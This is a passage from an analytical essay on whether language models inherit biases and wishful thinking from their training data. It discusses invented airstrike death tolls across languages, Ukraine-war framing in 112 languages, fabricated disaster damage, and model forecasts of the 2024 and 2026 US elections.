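Yet the same model could describe the distribution it failed to draw from in a single answer. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of probability that would have to move for the model's distribution to match the target. Across five tasks, the error was 0.52 when GPT-4o drew one answer at a time and 0.03 when it described the whole distribution. This comparison slightly overstates how well the model describes distributions, because the prompt had already stated the target.

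An opinion survey is a harder test because the model has to supply the distribution itself. The researchers took 100 questions the Pew Research Center had asked Americans and had GPT-4o answer as imaginary respondents with a given age, sex, race, education, income and party. They repeated some respondent-question pairs 50 times, and 57% of those pairs produced the same answer every time. The pooled answers missed the real results by 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the researchers asked GPT-4o how the public had answered.

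Post-training makes the problem worse. In three families of models, the average error on five drawing tasks was about 0.2 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the chat models. In a fourth family, OLMo-2, the error rose at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44.

This offers another explanation for two of the findings on ideals. GPT-4's tendency to answer 3 resembles GPT-4o's tendency to answer 42 and 7. And if post-training makes a model give the single most typical answer, its figures for quantities such as parking tickets should fall below the average more often, which could be why chat models' answers seemed to shift further toward the ideal than base models' did. This explanation doesn't account for the glubbing result, where reversing the grades changed the answer although the distribution stayed the same.

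*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the researchers' summary of their own work, attributes the ideals to training data in one passage and lists their origin as an open question in another. The evidence better supports calling it an open question.

### Invented people and stated chances

When a model invents a person, its idea of what is ideal can affect that person's qualities as well as the numbers. In another of Sivaprasad and colleagues' experiments, based on one by Bear and Knobe, GPT-4 rated short descriptions from 0 to 7. A 25-year-old teacher who captivates her students and single-handedly raised their test scores was rated 1 as an average high-school teacher, 7 as an ideal one and 6.5 as a prototypical one. Rarity still mattered, as a toy-sized purple dog with gigantic ears got 4.5 as an ideal dog but only 1 as a prototypical one. A user who asks for "a typical teacher" may therefore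 get an unusually good one, and a set of invented case studies may contain too many successes.

Stating a probability is closer to describing a distribution than to drawing from it. In the glubbing experiment, the averages stayed accurate while the first numbers moved. People likewise guess hopefully about a card but assess its chances fairly. So the evidence on spontaneous numbers gives little reason to expect a model's considered forecast to lean toward what somebody hoped for.

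The distinction disappears if a forecaster estimates the probability by having the model write many scenarios and counting the results. A chat model that gives club A a 54% chance of beating club B might have A win nearly all of 100 invented matches, just as GPT-4o turned 70% into 100%. It might do so whether the four points above 50% came from fans' hopes or from A's better form, so the forecaster can learn very little from the invented wins about how strongly those hopes affected the model.

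For simulated data, it is safer to ask the model for the whole distribution, check it against any real figures, and sample from it with an ordinary random-number generator. If each simulated respondent must answer separately, Jang and colleagues found that rewording the question and shuffling the options between calls reduced the error by 21%. Neither method removes a slant already in the distribution the model describes.

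## Invented death tolls in the languages of two sides

Researchers can compare a made-up death toll for a real airstrike with the record, which they can't do with the age of an imaginary patient. It is also easier to guess whose text a model has learned from, because the two sides in a war often write in different languages. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, how many people had died in particular airstrikes. Its estimates were about a third lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked.

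The researchers' checks suggest that the model invented death tolls mainly because it hadn't learned the real ones and used figures from better-known attacks, even though its answers look as if it had absorbed each side's version of the war.

### A hundred airstrikes in four languages

The study covered Israeli strikes on Palestinians and Turkish strikes on Kurds:

1. The researchers searched a public dataset of violent events, compiled largely from international news, for entries that mentioned airstrikes. They randomly chose 50 strikes from each conflict.
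2. For each strike they wrote a question that named the attacker, the date and the place. One asked how many people an Israeli airstrike on the Nuseirat refugee camp had killed on 21 August 2014.
3. GPT-3.5 translated the question into Hebrew and Arabic, or into Turkish and Northern Kurdish. It also translated an instruction to answer as an expert in quantitative military history.
4. In each language, the model answered every question 50 times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
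5. GPT-3.5 translated the answers back into English, and the researchers coded them by hand. Native speakers checked a random sample.

The researchers chose the expert role and the wording because these produced the most usable numbers. The study therefore shows how GPT-3.5 answered when pushed for a figure, which is when fabrication is most likely.

Estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (standard error 11) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (standard error 12). Each percentage is relative to the average of the two languages' estimates. If that average were 100 deaths, a 34% gap would mean 117 deaths in Arabic and 83 in Hebrew. The Hebrew figure would then be 29% below the Arabic figure, and the Arabic figure 41% above the Hebrew one. The University of Zurich's news release about the study, *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*, reports the Arabic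 estimates as 34% higher, which matches neither of these percentages.

The model also denied some strikes or described a different event. Kazenwadel and Steinert's *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT* (2023), an earlier version of the study with ten strikes per conflict and ten answers per question, gives the clearest counts. Of 100 answers in each language, 29 in Hebrew and 38 in Turkish did this, compared with 5 in Arabic and none in Kurdish. The larger study lists 50, 52, 7 and 0, in the same order, but gives no totals. If these were counts out of 2,500 answers per language, denials would be too rare to widen the gap to more than 50%, as the study reports they do when each counts as zero deaths.

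The researchers also asked more generally what had happened in an Israeli strike. The Arabic answers mentioned dead children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often.

The amount of text in each language doesn't explain the gap, which was almost the same in both conflicts. In one, the attacker's language is Hebrew, which has about 9 million speakers, compared with about 380 million for Arabic. In the other, the attacker's language is Turkish, which has 90 to 100 million speakers, compared with 15 to 20 million for Northern Kurdish.

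### A favoured account is not a favoured outcome

Governments that bomb people have reasons to play down the deaths, and the people they bomb have reasons to report many. Steinert and Kazenwadel expected models to pick up this difference. But this difference is about what each side wants others to believe, while wishful thinking is about the outcome people want.

On the victims' side, wishful thinking and advocacy would push death tolls in opposite directions. Palestinians may want the world to know how many people a strike killed, but they did not want those people to die. If their hopes had shaped Arabic text as a fan's hopes shape a forecast, the Arabic tolls would be too low. On the attacker's side, both motives can favour a low figure. A Hebrew writer might prefer one out of hope that the strike had spared civilians, or to protect the army's reputation.

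Each explanation therefore predicts a different pattern of errors:

| Explanation | Tolls in the attacker's language | Tolls in the victims' language |
|---|---|---|
| Hope that few people died | Too low | Too low |
| Each side's favoured account | Too low | Too high |
| Tolls borrowed from better-known attacks | Too high | Too high, by more |

To see which pattern holds, Steinert and Kazenwadel searched a news archive for Arabic reports from the day of each Israeli strike and the three days after it. They recorded the toll for that strike, excluding running totals for several attacks. The Arabic news figures matched those in the dataset, which come mostly from international reports. GPT-3.5's Arabic answers were significantly higher than both. They report that its Hebrew answers also exceeded the Arabic news figures, although their chart shows only the Arabic answers. These results fit the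 pattern in the last row.

Exaggeration in the Arabic press is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Other slanted text could still contribute, since the model probably also learned from blogs and social media. For five strikes, the researchers found that GPT-3.5's Arabic answers were consistently more negative in tone than Arabic news articles. They found no archive of Hebrew or Kurdish news to search. The same pattern would appear if borrowing inflated the tolls in both languages and Hebrew text that plays down deaths partly lowered the Hebrew figures.

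### How a model borrows a toll

Steinert and Kazenwadel's explanation can be broken into steps:

1. The question identifies a strike by its attacker, place and date. Many documents mention the attacker and the place together, but few mention that date as well.
2. The model therefore has only a weak link, or none, between that strike and its toll.
3. The rest of the question resembles reports of better-known attacks, which contain tolls of their own. Some of these are running totals for a whole war.
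4. The model gives one of those numbers as its answer.
5. Attacks often become well known because they kill many people, so the borrowed number tends to be too high.
6. The deadliest attacks on Palestinians probably get more coverage in Arabic than in Hebrew, so the borrowed number is higher in Arabic.
7. If a language has no similar attack to borrow from, the model denies the strike or describes something else.

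A small example shows how this can imitate a partisan slant. Suppose that one strike on a town killed 4 people and another killed 40, and that every report of both is accurate. In the victims' language, nine reports in ten are about the deadlier strike. In the attacker's language, half of them are. A user asks about the smaller strike, and the model ignores the date and picks tolls in proportion to how often they appear. Its average answers will be

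0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 4 = 36.4 in the victims' language

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 4 = 22 in the attacker's language.

The second figure is 40% lower than the first, and both are far above the true toll of 4. The victims' side wrote more about its worst losses, as most communities do, but nobody exaggerated or engaged in wishful thinking.

The last step has some direct support. In the Turkish news, the researchers found a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, and that toll was one, while the dataset lists five. When they asked GPT-3.5 in Turkish about Kurdish deaths in these strikes, it often described 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave. The number comes from a real event in 2021, when the Kurdish militant group PKK killed 13 Turkish captives.

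However, the researchers counted such answers as evasive and left them out of the 33% gap. The idea that the model borrowed the numbers behind the gap from other attacks is an inference. The researchers published the model's answers, so someone could check how often an invented toll matches the toll of a more famous attack nearby.

Kurdish also doesn't fit this explanation well. If thin coverage leads to denials, GPT-3.5 should have given many in Kurdish, which has so little text, but it gave none. Perhaps denials depend on the share of a language's text that is about such strikes, rather than on the total amount of text. Or GPT-3.5 may have been worse at detecting in Kurdish that it lacked the information to answer.

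### Borrowing from true statements

Experiments with text in which nobody has a stake confirm that models borrow in this way. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on pairs of statements built from randomly chosen pieces of text. The statements in each pair shared most of their wording but had different endings, and one appeared more often. Given the opening of the rarer statement, the models often supplied the ending of the more common one.

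These errors became more frequent as the ratio of the common statement to the rarer one rose from 2:1 to 100:1, and as the words distinguishing the two statements made up a smaller part of the opening. In the airstrike questions, often only the date distinguishes one strike from others on the same place. Larger models made more of these errors than smaller ones, although the largest had only 13 billion parameters.

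Real training text gives similar results. In Kang and Choi's *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023), the model GPT-J answered that Google owned Bell Labs. The correct answer was Nokia, but 5,167 documents in GPT-J's training text mentioned Bell Labs with Google, and only 1,744 mentioned it with Nokia. In 38% of all GPT-J's errors, the word it gave appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. For the rarest facts, the share was 95%.

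*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows mathematically that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, for example, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The death toll of a minor airstrike is much the same kind of fact, since a model can't work it out from the rest of the text.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and Steinert and Kazenwadel ran only a small test on a newer one. They repeated the test on ten strikes per conflict with GPT-4 and found the same pattern, but with fewer denials and fewer exact figures.

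Newer models still sometimes follow familiar associations. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described one of two similar scientists and added a fact that ruled out the other. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. Models made many of these errors even though they could state the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to how often associations appear in pretraining text, but their test measured only the models' answers.

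### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin's *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) is the largest recent study of how language affects a model's account of a war. In September 2026, he gave GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian version. In one pair, the pro-Russian version blamed the war on NATO's expansion and the pro-Ukrainian version blamed it on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model scored its agreement with every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which produced 67,200 responses.

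Chupilkin's measure, which he calls balance, is

balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements.

The score runs from −100 to 100 and is negative when the model agreed more with Ukraine's side. A habit of agreeing with everything would raise both averages equally and cancel out, unlike in OptimismBench's Skew score.

The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts:

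| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

The gap between Ukrainian and Russian is 25.5 points, and most of it comes from the Ukrainian answers. Chupilkin also gave each country a score based on its official languages, and the average was −47.92, only three points from the Russian score. The Russian score may be this close to the average partly because Russian text does not come only from Russia's side. Kazenwadel and Steinert left this war out of their first study because people speak Russian in both countries.

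The country scores matched political differences fairly well. Scores leaned more toward Russia in countries where more people view Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and in those that gave Ukraine less support in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183). Among 41 donors, countries that gave more aid relative to the size of their economies had more pro-Ukrainian scores (−0.71). These relationships all held in all three models.

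Some of the variation may reflect how well the models handle each language. Since they lean toward Ukraine in all of them, a language that makes their answers more lukewarm will appear to favour Russia. For example, agreement of 20 with Russia and 80 with Ukraine gives a balance of −60, while 35 and 65 gives −30. The models were trained on little text in Sango, so uncertainty could produce part of its score. Uncertainty is less likely to explain the difference between Russian and Ukrainian, which both have plenty of text.

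It is also unclear whether the slant comes from the training text. Chupilkin did not trace it to that text, though he cites evidence that further pretraining on Chinese state media can change a model's answers. A sycophantic model might infer who is asking from the language of the question and answer a Ukrainian speaker differently, even if it had learned no slant from Ukrainian text. Asking the questions in English and stating the user's nationality would help separate these explanations. The same doubt applies to the airstrike study, which also tested only chat models.

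None of the twenty statements is a forecast. Most are about the causes of the war, its justification or the West's response to it. Two statements about what a lasting peace "requires", such as limits on Ukraine's military alliances, come closest, but they give a condition for peace rather than a prediction of whether it will come. Two others are about what a fair settlement should include, which is closer to a wish than to an expectation.

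The study finds that the account a model favours varies with the language, but it doesn't test whether the model's expectations vary too. A model could agree more strongly in Ukrainian that Crimea belongs to Ukraine and still give Ukraine the same chance of regaining it in every language.

### Damage that the picture does not show

Models can also borrow a fact when the correct answer is in front of them. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, showed satellite and aerial images to 27 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The images came from 43 disasters, and some dated from before the disaster, when every building was intact. The models had to say whether any buildings showed disaster damage. In some prompts, one extra sentence named a place without mentioning a disaster:

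| Place named in the prompt | Damage reported in images of intact buildings | Damage reported in images of damaged buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place shown | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place with no well-known disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

In one example, a model correctly reported no damage in a picture of the port of Beirut taken before the explosion of August 2020, but reported damage when the prompt named the port. Adding the month and year of the disaster to the place name raised the false alarm rate across all models to 21.6%. The models reported damaged buildings in 9.2% of responses to a plain grey image when the prompt gave the place and date, compared with 0.8% when it gave neither.

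Chen and colleagues went further than the other two studies in linking fabrications to training text. They first tested how well ten models with public weights answered questions about each disaster without images. The better the models answered, the more the disaster's place and date increased false alarms (a correlation of 0.55). In two versions of OLMo-2, a language model whose training text is public, answers were better for disasters that the text mentioned more often (correlations of 0.57 and 0.59).

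The correlation between mentions and false alarms was weak, at 0.24. This is not very surprising if mentions affect false alarms only through knowledge, since correlations of about 0.57 and 0.55 for the two steps would give an overall correlation of roughly 0.3. The mention counts also came from a public collection of web text, used in place of the models' own training data.

Chen and colleagues also tried four disasters from 2025 and 2026, testing each model only on those it did not recognise. Among models with public weights, adding a sentence that named the place and date did not increase the false alarm rate, which was 5.9% without the sentence and 3.6% with it. When the researchers attached the places and dates of famous disasters to the same images, the rate rose to 23.7%. This comparison suggests that the images and the mere presence of a place name are unlikely to explain the rise.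 The link to training text is still a correlation, because the researchers did not change any model's training text.

The place and date increased false alarms by 10.6 points in languages with large Wikipedia editions, such as French and Arabic, but by only 2.1 points in languages with small ones, such as Swahili and Hausa. French and Swahili speakers were not on opposite sides of these disasters, so a difference between languages in what a model makes up doesn't by itself show that the model has learned either side's hopes, or even either side's account.

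The people who wrote about the Beirut explosion wished it had never happened, yet their text probably helped teach models to report damage there. Frequent coverage can therefore lead a model to fabricate something the writers did not want. If one side wanted an event, such as a famous victory, and also wrote about it constantly, coverage and desire would both favor the same fabrication. An event that one side wanted but seldom mentioned would be a better test of inherited wishful thinking.

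## Forecasts of the 2024 United States election

Chupilkin's statements about Ukraine measured which side models favour, but not what they expect to happen. Researchers asked models about both for the 2024 US presidential election. Voters tend to expect their own candidate to win. If models inherited that habit from partisan text, those that prefer the Democrats should overrate the Democrats' chances. Most models did prefer the Democrats, and some forecasts leaned the same way, but those forecasts have several possible explanations other than wishful thinking.

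### Nearly every model voted for Biden

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 18 chat models choose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, then the expected Democratic candidate. They ran each model 100 times, with a prompt designed to get past refusals, and swapped the order of the names in half the runs. Sixteen models chose Biden every time. Alpaca chose him 84 times and Gemini Pro 1.0 chose him 74 times.

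A model that votes for Biden 100 times out of 100 might still prefer him only slightly, because chat models tend to repeat their most probable answer. But the models' longer answers also favored Biden. When Potter and colleagues asked about the negative effects of each candidate's policies, the models refused to answer 35.6% of the time for Biden and 16.9% of the time for Trump.

The researchers also tested three base models:

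| Model | Votes for Biden and Trump, base | Votes for Biden and Trump, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 85–15 | 100–0 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 47–53 | 100–0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 100–0 | 100–0 |

All 15 of Llama's votes for Trump came when his name was listed first. On policy questions, the base models' answers were more positive about Biden than about Trump, but the difference was smaller than in their chat versions. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened a preference that was already partly there. A chat model's vote isn't a forecast, and it is a poor guide to what the writers of its training text wanted.

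### A 95% chance of a Harris win

The day before the election, Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024), in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, published a forecast by a language model. By then, Kamala Harris had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. The method had four steps:

1. The prompt tells the model that it is an impartial election prediction machine and asks what percentage of the vote a candidate will win in a particular state.
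2. The researchers read off the probability that the model gives to each whole number from 0 to 100, and treat these probabilities as its forecast.
3. For each state, they calculate the chance that one candidate's share is larger than the other's.
4. They combine the 50 states and the District of Columbia, giving each its number of electoral votes.

The model's estimates for 2020 were off by less than half a percentage point on average, but its training data probably included those results. For 2024, it predicted that Harris would win 303 electoral votes to Trump's 235 and gave her a 95% chance of winning. Trump won by 312 to 226 and took all seven swing states.

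Bradshaw and colleagues noticed that models favoured Democrats in swing states but not in safe ones. Inherited wishful thinking could produce this pattern, since people's desires affect their predictions most in close contests. However, a small lean towards Democrats in every state would look much the same, because two extra points for Harris could change the predicted winner in Pennsylvania but not in Alabama. Comparing the errors in vote share between swing and safe states would help distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers couldn't do this before the results were in.

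The model may also have been repeating the previous election. The states that Biden won in 2020 were worth 303 electoral votes in 2024, after the census changed the allocation. The matching total doesn't prove that the model picked the same states, but a forecaster with no recent information might well start from the last result.

News coverage is another possible source. GPT-4o's training text ended in October 2023, after newspapers had reported four criminal indictments of Trump and a better midterm election for the Democrats than many had expected. A reader who didn't care who won could have taken both as bad signs for Trump.

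The researchers also invented contests between five Republicans and five Democrats for 2016, 2020 and 2024. The model favoured the Democrats except when Trump was the Republican candidate in 2016, the year he won. Because this lean extends to so many candidates, it probably doesn't come only from news about Trump. It could still come from general expectations about the two parties, whether or not people's hopes shaped those expectations.

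### States that err together

The 95% figure is too confident, because the calculation treats the states as independent. If *p* is Harris's chance of winning a state with *e* electoral votes, that state contributes the factor

(1 − *p*) + *p* × *z*^*e*.

Bradshaw and colleagues multiply the factors for all the states. The coefficient of *z*^270 in the product is the chance that Harris gets exactly 270 electoral votes. This method is correct only if the state results are independent of one another.

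Suppose seven swing states are the same size, Harris has a 75% chance of winning each, and she needs four of them. If the results are independent, she has a 93% chance of winning the election and about a one in 16,000 chance of losing all seven states. If the same candidate always wins all seven, those chances are 75% and 25%. Real elections fall somewhere in between. A late change in the national mood, or a group of voters that everyone has overlooked, affects many states at once.

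Forecasts of the 2026 Senate elections had errors of this kind. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave the Democrat a 43% chance in Iowa on the eve of the vote and a 38% chance in Kansas a week earlier. The Democrats won both races. Akashic's *The 2026 forecast* allowed for shared errors by including a national swing in each of its 50,000 simulated elections.

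Shared errors also limit what researchers can learn about a model's bias. Bradshaw and colleagues start from the states because two candidates in 51 places provide 102 data points instead of two. But if the errors in any two of *n* places have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent results. For 51 places and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 1.2. The two candidates' shares in a state add little to each other either, because what one gains the other mostly loses.

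The 2024 forecast is therefore close to a single data point. A model with no partisan lean would still overestimate the Democrats in about half of all elections, so overestimating Harris is weak evidence of one.

### An implied winner that changes with the topic

Many chat models refuse to name the winner of a future election, so *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) looked for forecasts in their answers to other questions. The researchers queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, using 573 questions in 22 variations. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* reports a total of more than 16 million responses.

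Some of the questions asked the models to predict exit polls, which are surveys of people who have just voted. A model predicted how voters as a whole would answer, and separately how each candidate's voters would answer. The researchers then worked out how large each candidate's group had to be for these predictions to fit together. With only Harris and Trump in the race, the calculation is

answer among all voters = *b* × answer among Harris voters + (1 − *b*) × answer among Trump voters,

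where *b* is Harris's implied share of the vote. If a model expects 20% of Harris voters, 60% of Trump voters and 40% of all voters to call crime the most important issue, it implies that the two groups are the same size.

The winner implied by GPT-4o's predictions depended on the topic. Questions about policy issues, such as education and climate change, tended to point to Harris, while questions about the candidates, the federal government and life for the next generation tended to point to Trump. Some predictions didn't fit any split of the vote. For example, GPT-4o predicted that the share of voters saying life would get better for the next generation would be lower overall than among any candidate's supporters, which is impossible if every voter supports one of the candidates.

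A model with inherited wishful thinking about Harris should have overrated her chances on every topic, but this method is too sensitive to stereotypes to rule out such a bias in GPT-4o. In the crime example, suppose the model exaggerates how worried Trump voters are and predicts that 80% of them, instead of 60%, would give that answer. If its other figures stay the same, Trump's implied share falls from 50% to 33%, even though the model's bias toward Harris has not increased. Models do stereotype voters. When Bradshaw and colleagues asked for the vote of a random member of a group, the model gave almost all the probability to the candidate most of the group would be expected to prefer.

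### Overrating Harris's popularity

In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) used the same data to compare models' exit-poll predictions with real polls. They compared answers from nine model configurations with five polls from July to October 2024 on one question, whether voters have a favourable opinion of a candidate.

All nine models overestimated Harris's favourability on average. The middle estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it above 80%. Giving a model internet access did not reliably reduce the error.

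For Trump, the errors were mostly 5 to 10 points. The models' estimates were too low compared with the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls and too high compared with the other three. The nine estimates were also closer together than those for Harris.

Parikh and colleagues write that this resembles a left-leaning error, but they give other possible reasons for it. The training text may over-represent certain media or online communities, so the models learn a distorted picture of the public. Harris also became the candidate only that summer, so the models had much less information about her as a candidate than about Trump. Her favourability also differs from her chance of winning, since people sometimes vote for a candidate they dislike.

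The small errors for Trump don't rule out a partisan lean. If a model adds six points to every candidate's favourability, and a lean toward Democrats adds another six to Harris's and takes six from Trump's, its estimate will be 12 points too high for Harris and exactly right for Trump. A model with no partisan lean could produce the same two estimates if it had too little information about Harris.

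The data may already help distinguish these explanations, because Cen and colleagues asked the same question about Biden, a Democrat who appeared often in the models' training text. If the models overestimated his favourability as much as Harris's, a lack of text about Harris would be a poor explanation for the error. Comparing the predictions with the actual exit polls would also be fairer, because some of the five polls covered all adults, not just voters.

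### A better economy under Harris

Forecasts of what a president would achieve also favored Harris. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, Ghenis asked models to write a scene set in January 2026, in which an economist at the US central bank reviews the data for 2025. Either Harris or Trump had won the election, depending on the prompt. Each prompt included past figures, and the scene had to end with the figure for 2025. Ghenis ran 500 trials for each model and measure.

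GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok all gave better figures under Harris, while Claude and Gemini refused to answer. The table shows how much better her figures were than Trump's:

| Measure for 2025 | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP per person, in 2017 dollars | $388 higher | $802 higher |
| Poverty rate (Supplemental Poverty Measure) | 1.76 points lower | 3.42 points lower |
| Fine particles in the air, in micrograms per cubic metre | 1.26 lower | 1.51 lower |

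These are conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a particular candidate wins, not who will win. A model could assign a 100% probability to a Trump victory and still forecast less poverty under Harris.

The forecasts may reflect a belief about policy. The poverty measure in the table fell to 7.8% in 2021, when a Democratic government temporarily expanded a tax credit for families with children, and rose to 12.4% the next year, after the expansion ended. A model that predicted Harris would restore the expansion could forecast a fall as large as Grok's without preferring her. A preference for Harris could also result from that belief, since people often support a candidate because they expect good results.

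On the other hand, all three measures favour the same candidate, and a new president has less than a year to affect them. Partisan writers might well promise such quick results, and asking for a story may have encouraged the models to imitate them. The developer's politics are unlikely to explain the gaps, at least for Grok, which had the largest ones even though Elon Musk, who runs the company behind it, campaigned for Trump.

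Economic results can't fully show whether the models' forecasts were biased. The forecasts for a Trump presidency can be compared with what happened in 2025, but nobody will know the figures for a Harris presidency. If the Trump forecasts are worse than the real figures, the models may have been biased against him or too pessimistic about that year whoever won.

### The 2026 midterms

Informal tests before the November 2026 congressional elections show little sign of a general lean toward Democrats. Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, asked ten chatbots who would win each chamber. When given polls, betting markets and Wheeler's own forecast, all ten predicted that the Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without that material, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate.

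Earlier in the year, six models had also predicted a Democratic House and a Republican Senate in *What is the most likely outcome of the 2026 U.S. midterm elections?*, a debate staged by the AI company Opper. Their forecasts were not independent, because the models could read one another's arguments, and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed its answer after doing so.

The Democrats won both chambers, so the models that expected a Republican Senate were too pessimistic about the Democrats, whereas hope for a Democratic win would have made them too optimistic. Their answer was reasonable at the time. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports that Polymarket's average chance of a Democratic Senate between late May and election day was 52%. By the eve of the election, the chance was 76%.

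Neither test involved asking the models for probabilities or checking which party they preferred, but Wheeler's comparison shows that a chatbot's forecast can depend heavily on what it has just read. As he points out, ten models that consult the same few websites do not provide ten opinions. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an audit in which each model receives the same ten search results, selected from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, before it answers questions such as which party will win the Senate. Differences in the articles they found therefore can't explain any disagreement between the models.

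### Simulated voters in South Korea

Outside the United States, different models have leaned toward opposite sides in the same election. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, Kang (2026) created 5,000 imaginary voters from South Korean census and survey data and had models vote as each of them. The study covered six elections from 2017 to 2025 and four models.

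For South Korea's 2025 presidential election, Qwen3, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, overestimated the progressive side by 11.8 percentage points. EXAONE, made by the South Korean company LG, was off by 17.2 points in the conservative direction. If Korean writers' hopes had given both models the same lean, the errors should have been in the same direction. However, the two companies may have used different Korean text, and they trained their assistants separately.

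With a plain prompt, 97% of the politically moderate voters chose the progressive candidate. The figure fell to 82% when the prompt described each voter's background, and to 59% when it also explained where the parties stood and told the model not to answer from an AI's point of view. A model that always gives its most probable answer could turn a slight lean among moderates into a nearly unanimous vote, so the 97% may not reflect an extreme preference.

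Other errors had little to do with either side's hopes. In parliamentary elections, the simulation underestimated progressives in their regional stronghold and conservatives in theirs. In the 2017 presidential election, it gave the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo 0.9% of the vote, then 18.8% after Kang rewrote the description of the race. He actually received 21.4%. A candidate's simulated share can evidently depend more on how the prompt presents him than on any preference in the model.

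### Separating preference from expectation

None of these studies asked the same base and chat models both whom they would vote for and who would win. The models that Potter and colleagues tested would suit that comparison. Mixtral split its votes evenly before post-training and always voted for Biden after it. If its forecasts for elections after its knowledge cutoff also shifted toward the Democrats, post-training would probably be the source of both the preference and the expectation. If the base model already overrated the Democrats' chances as much as the chat model did, the training text would explain the forecasts better than the model's vote would.

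Even a lean in the base model could come from information instead of desire. To check this, researchers could give the model the same polls with the parties' real names in half the prompts and neutral labels in the other half. Some of the polls would show its preferred party ahead and others would show it behind. If the forecast changes when only the names do, it depends on something besides the polls. That could still be knowledge, such as that polls have underestimated one party before, so researchers would have to compare the forecasts with the results of many elections to see whether the adjustment makes them more accurate.

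Detecting a small lean in a model's forecasts takes many elections. Suppose a model overestimates its preferred party by one point on average, but its error varies between elections with a standard deviation of three points. Over *n* elections, the standard error of the average is 3/√*n*, so it takes 36 elections for a one-point lean to be twice its standard error. The United States would need more than 140 years to hold that many presidential elections, so a proper test has to include other countries.

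## Training text or later training: where the slant enters

In May 2026, two teams gave seemingly opposite answers about where models get their slant toward particular countries. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, concluded that governments already affect models' answers through the text they control. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, concluded that the slant comes from post-training. Neither team asked models for forecasts, but wishful thinking inherited from writers would have to enter a model through its training text, as Waight and colleagues say political slant does.

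### Who wrote the text

Most large models learn from some version of Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of more than 300 billion web pages. The collection leaves out pages that require a login, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out, so it misses much of social media. Fans who argue in a private group are therefore less likely to influence a model than fans who blog.

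English is by far the most common language in training text. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) cites shares of about 93% for GPT-3 and about 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2. The amount of text in other languages doesn't follow the number of speakers. According to *Apertus* (2025), Polish makes up 3.0% of the documents in a large public collection of non-English web pages, while Standard Arabic makes up 1.3%.

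*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) analysed the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites to learn who runs them. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, and most of the sites the team could locate were from the United States or the United Kingdom. The individuals who ran sites mostly had creative or media jobs. This method can't identify people who post on somebody else's site, such as the members of a fan forum.

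Spelling also suggests that American writers dominate. Where American and British spellings differ, the six pretraining corpora that Nayeem and Rafiei checked used the American one 73 to 87% of the time. The share was similar, 76%, in 21 public post-training datasets. Many people outside the United States use American spelling, so this is only a rough guide to nationality, but it suggests that both stages of training overrepresent similar writers.

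Developers then discard much of what they collect. GPT-3's developers used a filter that favoured pages resembling books, Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes rebuilding this filter and testing it on American school newspapers. *Language Models* (2023) summarises the findings as showing that such filters can favour writing typical of wealthier or more educated groups, and that their scores don't reflect whether a text is true. A well-edited column that overrates the local team should therefore pass such a filter easily.

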